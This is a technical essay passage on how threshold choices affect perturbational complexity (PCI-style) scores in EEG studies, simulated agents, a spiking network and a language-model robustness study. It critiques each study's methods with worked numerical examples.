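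The third rule sets the cut-off at the mean amplitude. Schartner, Seth and colleagues (2015), in *Complexity of Multi-Dimensional Spontaneous EEG Decreases during Propofol Induced General Anaesthesia*, applied it to EEG from seven healthy people before, during and after anaesthesia. They used the Hilbert transform to get each channel's amplitude envelope over time, and marked a 1 wherever the envelope was above its own mean. Complexity fell under anaesthesia. They point out that on spontaneous activity the Lempel-Ziv score strictly reflects only differentiation, not integration.

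*Assessing the state of consciousness for individual patients using complex, statistical stimuli* applied the same cut-off to evoked responses. The researchers played sounds such as rain or bubbling water and scored the EEG around the moment the sound's statistics changed. Awake healthy people and minimally conscious patients scored higher than sleeping volunteers and unresponsive patients. But the analysed window started before the change, and the rule marks ones before the change as readily as after it. When the researchers scored a silent period after the sound, the groups still differed overall, but the awake groups no longer differed significantly from the unresponsive patients. Part of the score therefore seems to come from activity that the change in the sound didn't cause, although the brain may not have fully settled during the short silence.

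In a network, an experimenter can avoid that weakness by applying the rule to the paired difference, which contains only what the pulse caused, but the rule still loses the size of the response. The next table shows how many of a channel's 100 time steps become ones when each cut-off is computed from that channel alone. The z-score rule uses the signed response, and the other two use its absolute value.

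| Response of the channel | z-score above 2 | Above the median | Above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 at every step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 at 10 steps, otherwise 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 at 50 steps, otherwise 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 at 90 steps, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Random, with a size of about 0.000001 | About 2 | 50 | About 42 |

All three rules miss the steady response in the first row but assign ones to the negligible response in the last row. Computing one cut-off for the whole matrix fixes the first problem, because a steady strong channel then stands out from weak channels. It doesn't fix the second if the whole network responds weakly, since multiplying every response by the same number leaves the binary matrix unchanged. Reporting the cut-off amplitude next to the score would let readers see whether the ones stand for large or tiny responses. The experimenter still has to choose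 the number in the rule (2, the median or the mean) and the entries over which to compute it.

### Comparing with other pulses or other weights

The experimenter can also generate other responses and set the cut-off from them. For example, if the pulse adds a direction that represents a concept to a layer's activations, the experimenter can add 1,000 random directions of the same length, one at a time, and use the resulting paired differences as the baseline. A response to the concept then counts as significant if it is larger than random pulses of equal strength would plausibly produce.

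For small pulses, this is equivalent to adding noise at the pulsed layer with one particular noise level. If the layer has D units, a random pulse of length |p| shifts each later unit by an amount with standard deviation |J_i||p|/√D, where |J_i| is the unit's overall sensitivity. The response to the chosen pulse, in those units, is

√D cos θ_i

where θ_i is the angle between the pulse and the direction to which the unit is most sensitive. With 768 units and a threshold of 4.9, a unit gets a 1 if cos θ_i is above about 0.18 in absolute value. Neither the pulse's strength nor a noise level σ appears in the formula. Running more random pulses makes the threshold more precise but doesn't push it towards 0, because the experimenter compares one response with the spread of single responses.

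The comparison shows whether the network responds unusually strongly to this pulse. This is useful for a targeted pulse, but PCI uses a magnetic pulse that isn't tuned to any particular pattern of neurons. If the pulse is random, it is another draw from the baseline, and at the 1% level its matrix would be empty about 99 times out of 100. The score would therefore be undefined for nearly every untargeted pulse, however complex the network's responses are.

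The experimenter also has to choose how to draw the random directions. If they are drawn uniformly, many pulses will point in directions along which the network's activations rarely vary. The experimenter can instead take the difference between the activations on two random texts and rescale it to the right length, which gives pulses that resemble ordinary changes in the network's activations. If later layers are more sensitive to such changes, the second method gives a higher threshold.

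The experimenter can also keep the pulse and change the network, using either an untrained copy with the same layers but new random weights, or a shuffled copy with the trained weights in random positions. Comparing the responses with those of the original network shows whether the result depends on training or on the arrangement of the weights. With a threshold of 0, as in the transformer example, the trained and untrained networks give the same matrix, so this comparison would reveal the problem.

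Shuffled copies of a trained network are poorly suited to setting a threshold for each entry, because unit 12 in the trained network has no counterpart in a shuffled copy. They are better suited to comparing whole scores. The experimenter binarizes the responses of the trained network and 99 shuffled copies by the same rule, computes a score for each, and checks where the trained network ranks. If the arrangement of the weights made no difference, the trained network would score above all 99 copies only one time in a hundred. This tests the significance of the score, but the individual responses still need a cut-off.

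The remaining choice is which properties the copy should preserve. Shuffling all the weights in a layer keeps their mean and spread. Shuffling only within each unit's row of incoming weights also keeps the row's norm, and therefore the unit's overall sensitivity to the layer below. An untrained copy may keep none of these, so its responses could differ from the trained network's in size alone.

The altered copy also has to be a fair comparison. *Response function as a quantitative measure of consciousness in brain dynamics* fitted a recurrent network to a monkey's brain activity and then removed every connection with a strength above 1. The activity, which had been chaotic, settled to a fixed point. This helps show the role of strong connections, but a network at a fixed point is easy to exceed in complexity. Sanz Perl and colleagues made a milder change by raising a single parameter known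 to suppress turbulence in the model, and the altered copies fitted brain recordings significantly worse. They used the copies to judge the fit, not to score the response to a pulse.

### The state-transition version of PCI

Comolatti, Pigorini and colleagues (2019), in *A fast and general method to empirically estimate the complexity of brain*, replaced the fixed threshold with one that is set automatically. They wanted to compute a score directly from the electrode signals, without reconstructing sources. The original threshold worked less well on these signals because fast oscillations at the scalp are often superimposed on larger, slower waves, and a single amplitude cut-off misses them. The new procedure has five steps.

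1. Average the trials and find the principal components of the response. These are weighted combinations of channels, ordered by how much of the response each accounts for. Keep enough of them to account for at least 99% of the response's strength, and drop any with a low signal-to-noise ratio.
2. For each component, compute the distance between its values at every pair of times, |v(t) − v(t′)|. Do this separately for the times before the pulse and the times after it, which gives a baseline distance matrix and a response distance matrix.
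3. Choose a scale ε and mark each distance as above or below it. Count how often the mark switches between one time step and the next. The average number of switches per entry is NST(ε), the number of state transitions at that scale.
4. Repeat this for many values of ε and find the value ε* at which the transitions in the response most exceed k times those in the baseline. The component's score is then

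 ΔNST = T_R [NST_res(ε*) − k NST_base(ε*)]

 where T_R is the number of time samples in the response.
5. Add up the scores of all the components.

A component of 100 time steps that alternates between 0 and 1 scores about 99, because with any ε between 0 and 1, each column of its distance matrix switches between near and far 99 times. A component of the same length that rises steadily scores at most 2, because each column switches at most twice, from far to near and back to far. A high total therefore requires many components that each keep moving back and forth.

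The constant k protects against counting noise. By default, the published code, renzocom's *PCIST (Python and Matlab)*, sets k to 1.2 and tries 100 values of ε. If a component behaves exactly the same after the pulse as before it, the difference in step 4 is −0.2 times the number of transitions. The maximum is therefore 0, reached at a scale too large for any transitions, and the component adds nothing.

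The measure works well on brains. In 382 sessions from 108 healthy people, it averaged 47.9 when they were awake and 14.2 when they were unconscious. The area under the ROC curve (1 is perfect separation) was 0.998, compared with 0.995 for the original PCI on the same data. Computing the measure took less than a second per session, compared with about 270 seconds for the original. Comolatti and colleagues then set a cut-off using the healthy people's data and applied it to patients. The measure identified 45 of 49 minimally conscious patients with 60 electrodes and 44 with 19.

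The score also works on other kinds of recording. In nine people with epilepsy, recorded with electrodes inside the brain, it was lower in sleep than in waking at all 42 stimulation sites. *Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice* reports averages of 45.5 for 31 awake mice and 16.5 for the same mice under anaesthesia. Unlike the original PCI, the score can exceed 1.

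In a deterministic network, the baseline can be a component that stays at one value before the pulse. All its distances are 0, so it has no transitions at any scale above 0, and the formula becomes

ΔNST = T_R × (the largest value of NST_res(ε) over all ε)

Every term is defined and k drops out, so the state-transition version is the easiest published form of PCI to apply to a network that never varies.

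However, without baseline transitions, the score doesn't penalize a tiny ε. If every response were a million times weaker, the best ε would be a million times smaller and the score would be the same, provided that rounding didn't interfere. According to the paper on mice, the score is low when the response is very small relative to the signal before the pulse, but a response in a deterministic network can't be small in that sense.

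The other safeguard, in step 1, also fails because without noise every component has an infinite signal-to-noise ratio, so none is dropped. If the first component accounts for 98.7% of the response and the second for 0.5%, both are needed to reach 99%. The second can then add as much to the total as the first, or more.

Using a recurrent network's raw activity before the pulse would bring back baseline transitions, and k would matter again. With paired differences, the experimenter has to set a minimum ε to exclude negligible responses, which is again a threshold. The experimenter also has to choose the 99%. Clinical researchers are still working out the settings for brains as well. Ziemann and colleagues cite later work on choosing them, in which the measure performed best on activity between 9 and 12 hertz.

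### Compression after two kinds of input

Some measures of a system's response need no significance test. Virmani and Nagaraj (2016), in *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information*, object that PCI rests on the averaged response to one type of pulse at one site, and that its designers never showed how its values correspond to amounts of integration and differentiation. They instead disturb each node of a network in turn with a random binary sequence, which has maximum entropy, and with a constant sequence, which has zero entropy. They measure how compressible the resulting activity is in each case and base the score on the difference for the node with the largest total effect.

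The constant signal takes the place of a baseline. An XOR node outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If one input receives the random sequence and the other is fixed, the node outputs either the random sequence or the same sequence with 0s and 1s swapped, so all of the variety passes through. An AND node outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it passes the random sequence on if the fixed input is 1 and outputs only zeros if the fixed input is 0. When a constant signal replaces the random sequence, both nodes give a constant output. The difference in complexity between the responses to the random and constant signals therefore shows how much of the injected variety reaches the rest of the network.

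Virmani and Nagaraj tested the measure on networks of three to five logic gates and found that it ranked them similarly to Φ averaged over all current states. Among three-gate networks, average Φ is 3.0 for XOR gates and 0.277 for AND gates. The agreement is encouraging because the measure takes less computation than Φ, but these networks are very small, and the agreement matters only to people who accept Φ.

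Logic gates and the spiking units in some artificial networks already produce zeros and ones, but most artificial units produce continuous values. Virmani and Nagaraj say that their method extends to networks that aren't binary, but an experimenter would first have to turn those values into symbols. With a median cut-off, a unit that the random signal shifts by a millionth could look as varied as one that it shifts by 10. The experimenter would also need to choose the amplitude and length of the random signal, and the compression method. Virmani and Nagaraj use either Lempel-Ziv complexity or a measure called Effort-To-Compress.

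### The slope of the response

The response function avoids binary symbols altogether. The researchers who proposed it for brain states recorded from 128 electrodes on the surface of a monkey's brain while it was awake, anaesthetized and recovering. For each two-second segment, they trained a recurrent network with one unit per electrode to predict the next sample from the current one. They then gave every unit the same tiny input h, between 0.0001 and 0.0005, and measured the average activity across the units a few milliseconds later. The response function χ is the slope of average activity against h:

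χ = change in average activity / change in h

Because the input is so small, the response grows in proportion to it, and the slope doesn't depend on the exact value of h. The slope was modestly lower under anaesthesia than in the other two states. The paper shows detailed results for only one animal, but reports that the same conclusions hold for the experiment's other recordings.

An experimenter could measure an artificial network's slope directly, without a fitting step. The input would have to be well above rounding error, since in bfloat16 adding 0.0005 to an activation of 1 gives 1.

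The slope measures sensitivity, which is only part of what PCI was designed to capture. If all units respond identically, the slope can be large while PCI would be close to 0. If half the units rise and half fall by equal amounts, the slope is 0 because the average doesn't change, however intricate the pattern is. The experimenter still chooses when to read the response and the direction of the input, which was the same for all units here. Results from the fitted networks also depend on how well those networks imitate the brain, which is a problem for neuroscience but not for someone studying the network itself.

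### Averaging the score over thresholds

If every threshold is arbitrary, one option is to compute the score at all of them and average the results. The average uses both strong and weak responses and avoids having to justify a particular cut-off, but it requires choosing how much weight to give each threshold.

The weighting of thresholds changes how the two networks from the earlier threshold example compare. Network A scores 0.62 for thresholds between 0.2 and 1, network B scores 0.62 between 2 and 10, and both score near 0 in the rest of the range from 0.2 to 10. If equal steps in the threshold count equally, A averages about 0.05 and B about 0.5, which makes B about ten times as complex, because most of the range lies above 2. If equal ratios count equally, the interval from 0.2 to 1 has the same weight as the interval from 2 to 10, and both networks average about 0.25.

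A third option is to average over equal steps in the active fraction. Like a quantile cut-off, this discards the size of the responses. The experimenter also has to leave out the unreliable ends of the range, and the choice of where to stop affects the average. The average doesn't show which thresholds produced it, so two networks with the same value may have quite different curves.

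## What published measurements on artificial networks did about the threshold

The simulated brains scored by Breyton and colleagues and in *Emergent complexity and rhythms in evoked and spontaneous dynamics* contain noise by design. Trained networks usually don't, so two researchers who scored such networks had no noise baseline for setting a threshold. Phua binarized the activity of small game-playing agents without publishing a cut-off. Sant'Ana (2024), in *Análise das representações internas em redes neurais de spike*, chose a network whose units output only 0 or 1.

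### Three agents and a pulse of noise

Phua's agents moved around a small grid for up to 32 steps per episode. They had to remember two brief cues and report first one and then the other when signalled. Phua trained them to copy a program that always gave the right move, and repeated the training 20 times per design from different random starting points.

| Agent | What carries information from one step to the next | Score (mean ± standard deviation) |
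|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Nothing | 0.84 ± 0.18 |
| Recurrent | 64 hidden units, updated at every step | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| Workspace | A recurrent layer, plus 4 memory slots of 16 numbers each | 0.33 ± 0.02 |

The workspace agent had the lowest PCI-style score by a wide margin. It should have had the highest if the score rose with integration, because its actions depend on a store that all its information passes through. Its score was 0.45 below the recurrent agent's, a gap more than 20 times the variation between trainings. The order of the other two agents is much less certain, because their scores differ by 0.06, only about 1.5 standard errors.

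Phua sends a pulse of noise into the workspace, records the workspace's subsequent states, binarizes them and compresses the result with a gzip-style program. The score is the size of the compressed file. The paper does not report the pulse strength, cut-off or baseline, and it names no code repository.

Phua also does not report how the scores were normalized, or what Phua pulsed and recorded in the two of the three agents that have no workspace. All three scores are below 1, so they cannot be raw file sizes, and Phua must have divided by something, perhaps the uncompressed size. In a separate noise test, Phua disturbed the hidden units of an agent without a workspace, and may have done the same for the recurrent agent here, but the feedforward agent has no such units.

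### A high score for an agent with no memory

The feedforward agent averaged 0.84, which suggests that the measure isn't detecting the response to the pulse. This agent computes each action from what it currently sees and stores nothing between steps. If the pulse lasts one step, the paired difference is exactly 0 from the next step on, unless the noise changed an action and the agent then saw a different part of the grid. An agent that can't carry a response forward by itself should therefore score near 0 or have no score.

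The likely reason is that the recipe compresses the activity after the pulse without subtracting the activity that would have occurred without it. An agent walking around a grid sees something new at most steps, and its activations change accordingly. These changes count toward the score, so the agents would probably get fairly similar scores with a pulse of size 0. Running that control would show how much the pulse contributed to each score.

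### Phua's explanations

Phua offers three possible reasons for the low workspace score and treats them as compatible with each other.

According to the first, many units depend on one shared state, so their activity becomes redundant and compresses well. Redundancy lowers the score at almost any cut-off. But the recipe records the slots, and the redundancy would appear in the units that read from them. In the agent as Phua describes it, the slots feed the part that chooses actions, and nothing in the design makes one slot resemble another.

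The second is that bottlenecks and normalization keep activity close to a few stable patterns, so a disturbance soon dies away, though Phua doesn't measure how fast. A memory slot keeps its contents, including any noise from the pulse, until the agent overwrites them, which makes rapid recovery inside the workspace less plausible.

The third possible explanation is that the other two agents score high because they behave erratically. An earlier experiment on the same task gives this some support. When Phua sent the cues only through the workspace, the feedforward and recurrent agents chose the right action on about 16% and 15% of steps, close to the 14% expected from guessing among the seven possible actions. If Phua wired the agents the same way for the complexity test, the test compared an agent that could do the task with two that couldn't.

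To separate useful complexity from failure, Phua also subtracted the score on incorrect trials from the score on correct ones. This removes any fixed difference in scale between designs, but the result would still reflect a difference in the size of activity between correct and incorrect trials. A measure of how widely the slots share information explained about 15% of the variation in the accuracy drop on unfamiliar episodes, and adding the complexity difference raised this only to about 17%.

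The way the slots fill up suggests another explanation. The agent writes into the first empty slot at each step, and once all four are full it overwrites only the first. The other three then never change, so three quarters of the recorded matrix repeats from step to step. If the remaining quarter is random, a perfect compressor would shrink the matrix to 0.25 of its length. Gzip also adds 18 bytes to every file, which is another 0.07 of the 256 bytes that 64 channels take up over 32 steps. The total of 0.32 is close to the published 0.33, though this may be a coincidence.

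According to a footnote in the paper, writes are sparse and the slots rarely all fill up, which would make the matrix even more repetitive. Either way, Phua compared a memory store that seldom changes with hidden units that update at every step. The store's low score would then reflect which part of the agent Phua recorded and have little to do with integration.

### Could the cut-off have produced the ordering?

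The unstated cut-off could also have produced the gap between the agents' scores by itself. Phua does not mention dividing by the source entropy to correct for sparse matrices. A perfect compressor shrinks a long random string with 23% ones to 0.78 of its length, which is the recurrent agent's score, and one with 6% ones to 0.33, which is the workspace agent's score.

A modest difference in activation size is enough to produce those active fractions, even if neither matrix contains any structure. Suppose both agents' activations are normally distributed around 0, and the cut-off is 1.2 standard deviations of the recurrent agent's activations, in either direction. The recurrent agent's matrix then has 23% ones. If the workspace agent's activations are 36% smaller, the same cut-off gives it 6%.

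This explanation requires a cut-off on absolute size. For Lempel-Ziv complexity, the mean is a more common cut-off. *Model selection in hybrid quantum neural networks* (2026) uses it as an example when describing how to score a model's outputs. With the mean as the cut-off, usually about half the values are active, and sparsity has little effect. The next table compares three cut-offs on an invented pair of recordings. In the recurrent agent, all 64 units vary at random around 0 and stay between −1 and 1, as units of this type do. In the workspace, 16 units vary at random, the other 48 are frozen, and values have a standard deviation of 1. The scores assume perfect compression of a long recording.

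| A unit gets a 1 when its value is | Recurrent agent | Workspace agent | Workspace agent, divided by source entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Above its own mean over time | 1 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Above 1 or below −1 | No ones, no score | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The first two rules reproduce Phua's ordering, although the workspace score nearly doubles from the first rule to the second, which includes the source entropy. Under the third rule, the recurrent agent has no score because its units can't reach the cut-off.

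The low workspace score would probably survive most reasonable cut-offs, mainly because of the frozen slots. The cut-off still affects how low the score is, and the paper gives no way to check this effect. The evidence supports Phua's fairly modest conclusion that a compressibility score doesn't mean the same thing in different architectures and that the result doesn't refute PCI in brains. It doesn't support the stronger reading that a shared workspace makes the response to a disturbance simpler, because the method never isolates that response. Repeating the analysis at several cut-offs and reporting the active fraction with each score would take little extra computing.

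### Four per cent noise

In a separate test, Phua added random noise to the workspace between writing and reading, and raised it until the workspace agent's reports were right only 75% of the time. This took a noise level of about 0.04, which is about 4% of the size of the signal because Phua had normalized the workspace values to a variance of 1. Without noise, the reports were always correct, and with noise of 0.10 they were close to chance.

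Two standard remedies didn't help. Accuracy fell to 75% at a noise level of 0.033 with dropout and weight decay during training, and at 0.035 with noise added to the workspace during training. An agent with an additional "self-model", a module that condenses the workspace and estimates the agent's confidence, kept more than 80% accuracy at 0.5, the highest level tested. But in a smaller run that trained this design five times, two of the five agents fell to 75% at about 0.17.

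Noise of 0.04 ruins a quarter of the workspace agent's reports but would barely alter a binary matrix. If the cut-off is 0 and the workspace values are normally distributed, the noise changes the sign of about 1.3% of them, which is on average fewer than one of the workspace's 64 numbers at each step. The agent's low complexity score is therefore compatible with its extreme sensitivity.

The result also matters for experimenters who use injected noise as a baseline. An experimenter who sets the noise to the largest level each agent tolerates would have to stay below 0.04 for the workspace agent but could use 0.5 for the self-model agent, judging by the main experiment. With the same number of runs, the self-model agent's threshold would be more than 12 times as high, relative to the workspace signal. The workspace agent might then have many more ones, and perhaps a very different score. Phua's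 table of complexity scores doesn't include the self-model agent, so its place in the ordering is unknown even under the original rule.

If the pulse was larger than about 4% of the signal, it could have changed the workspace agent's actions, so the agent would have seen different parts of the grid. The recorded activity would then mix the network's response to the pulse with its reaction to new surroundings.

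### A network that already outputs zeros and ones

Sant'Ana's network, described in a master's dissertation at the University of São Paulo, classifies small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. Its neurons imitate the spikes of living ones. At each time step, a neuron keeps half of its electrical potential and adds its weighted input. If the potential then exceeds 1, the neuron outputs a 1 (a spike) and its potential drops by 1. Otherwise it outputs 0. The network has two hidden layers of 300 neurons. After one pass through 60,000 training pictures, it classified about 94% of 10,000 test pictures correctly.

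A layer's spikes over time already form a binary matrix, which Sant'Ana gives as a reason for choosing PCI. The network is also silent without input, so it has no spontaneous activity to test the spikes against. The measurement therefore has no significance step, and every spike becomes a 1.

A change of input replaces the magnetic pulse. The network receives a "movie" with a new picture at every time step. The pictures show different examples of one digit for about 25 steps, then switch to another digit. Sant'Ana computed the score separately for each hidden layer in two experiments and reports the results as curves, without listing the values.

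The first experiment tracked the network through training. In the second hidden layer, the score started at 0 and rose continuously. In the first hidden layer, it rose sharply while the network could still classify almost nothing, then fell, and rose again once accuracy began to improve. The final rise happened at the same time in both layers, as training approached its plateau.

The second experiment simulated anesthesia in a trained network by multiplying every pixel's brightness by a number α between 0 and 1. Sant'Ana calls this a simplistic model that doesn't represent any particular drug. The second layer's score rose smoothly as the pictures got brighter. The first layer's score began rising steadily at α of about 0.35, where accuracy also started to climb. Sant'Ana concludes that PCI can distinguish stages of training and depths of anesthesia.

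### What the spikes leave open

A spiking network has an advantage over Phua's agents because its cut-off is part of the computation. The next layer receives only spikes, not the potentials behind them, so the experimenter doesn't choose a scale afterwards.

But the network still has a firing threshold, which the anesthesia experiment varies indirectly. Suppose the neurons have no constant bias term and receive the pixel brightness directly. Multiplying every pixel by α then multiplies each first-layer potential by α, which has the same effect on the spikes as raising the threshold from 1 to 1/α. At α = 0.35 the equivalent threshold is about 2.9. For the first layer, the anesthesia curve therefore plots score against threshold, and the score depends heavily on the threshold over part of the range. The second layer's curve is less directly related to the threshold because its inputs are spikes,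 which don't scale with α.

Dimming the pictures also weakens the pulse, because a dim 0 and a dim 1 differ less than a bright 0 and a bright 1. The experiment is therefore like putting a patient to sleep and turning down the coil at the same time. Casali and colleagues guarded against this by also using a stronger pulse during sleep, but Sant'Ana's design has no comparable control.

Every spike counts as a 1, whether or not the change of digit caused it. The network is silent without input, so all spikes depend on the input in some sense, but about 24 of every 25 steps show another picture of the same digit, and those pictures evoke spikes too. Much of the matrix therefore probably describes how the network normally responds to varied pictures. A layer may score high because it responds differently to every picture, even if its response to a change of digit is very simple.

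A paired run would isolate the response to the change. The experimenter would show the network two movies that are identical up to some step, then continue one with the same digit and switch the other to a new digit. Marking a 1 wherever exactly one of the two runs has a spike gives a binary difference without a threshold. Since any two different pictures produce some differences, a second pair of movies that continue with different pictures of the same digit would show how many differences to expect without a switch. This comparison needs no injected noise, but its baseline is variation across inputs.

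A low active fraction is also a problem, because a layer that is almost silent, early in training or under deep anesthesia, gives a sparse matrix whose score depends on very few spikes. For 300 neurons over 25 steps with only 10 spikes in total, a random matrix would have 8 or 9 pieces, so each extra piece adds about 0.12 to the score. This may have contributed to the early rise in the first layer. Sant'Ana links the difference between the layers to their weights, which changed much more during training in the first layer than in the second. Both explanations could be true. Plotting the number of spikes alongside the score would help to separate them, and would also show whether the second layer's initial 0 comes from a layer with no spikes, for which the formula has no value.

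Finally, the matrix omits potentials below the firing threshold. In a related experiment with slower movies and α = 0.4, the network could no longer name the digits because its output neurons stayed below threshold. Their potentials and the activity of the hidden layers still showed correlated fluctuations when the digit changed. Omitting these weaker responses is defensible for a score that describes what one layer passes to the next. It is a poorer choice for finding processing that a system can't report, which is the most useful application of PCI in patients.

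### Language models

Work on language models has adapted parts of this approach. Ugail and Howard computed their index for GPT-2-medium from its activations, without applying a pulse. In February 2026, Hughes and Nguyen disturbed GPT-5.2 Pro through its public interface, but had no access to its activations. They also needed a threshold to decide how large a change in the model's answers counts as a failure.

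They asked the model each question about itself in five wordings, and an automated judge graded each answer between 0 and 1. The robustness score, which is the mean grade minus 0.7 times the standard deviation across the five wordings, averaged 0.80. They then raised the temperature, shortened the context, framed the questions to encourage or discourage large claims about the self, and instructed the model to contradict its earlier self-description. A change of more than 0.15 in the direction opposite to the prediction generally counted as an inversion. The model passed none of the four tests, and three were inversions.

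The 0.15 cut-off was preset, not derived from the spread of the grades, although that spread was available. The standard deviation of the grades across wordings was between 0.09 and 0.14, depending on the question. If the disturbed answers varied as much, a change of 0.15 on one question would be 1.7 to 2.6 standard errors of the difference between two five-answer averages, so chance would occasionally produce a change that large, particularly on questions with more variable answers. The paper reports only whether each test passed, so readers would need the released raw outputs to see whether the three inversions were narrow or large. The judge was also GPT-5.2 Pro, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation, so its grades may share the tested model's biases.
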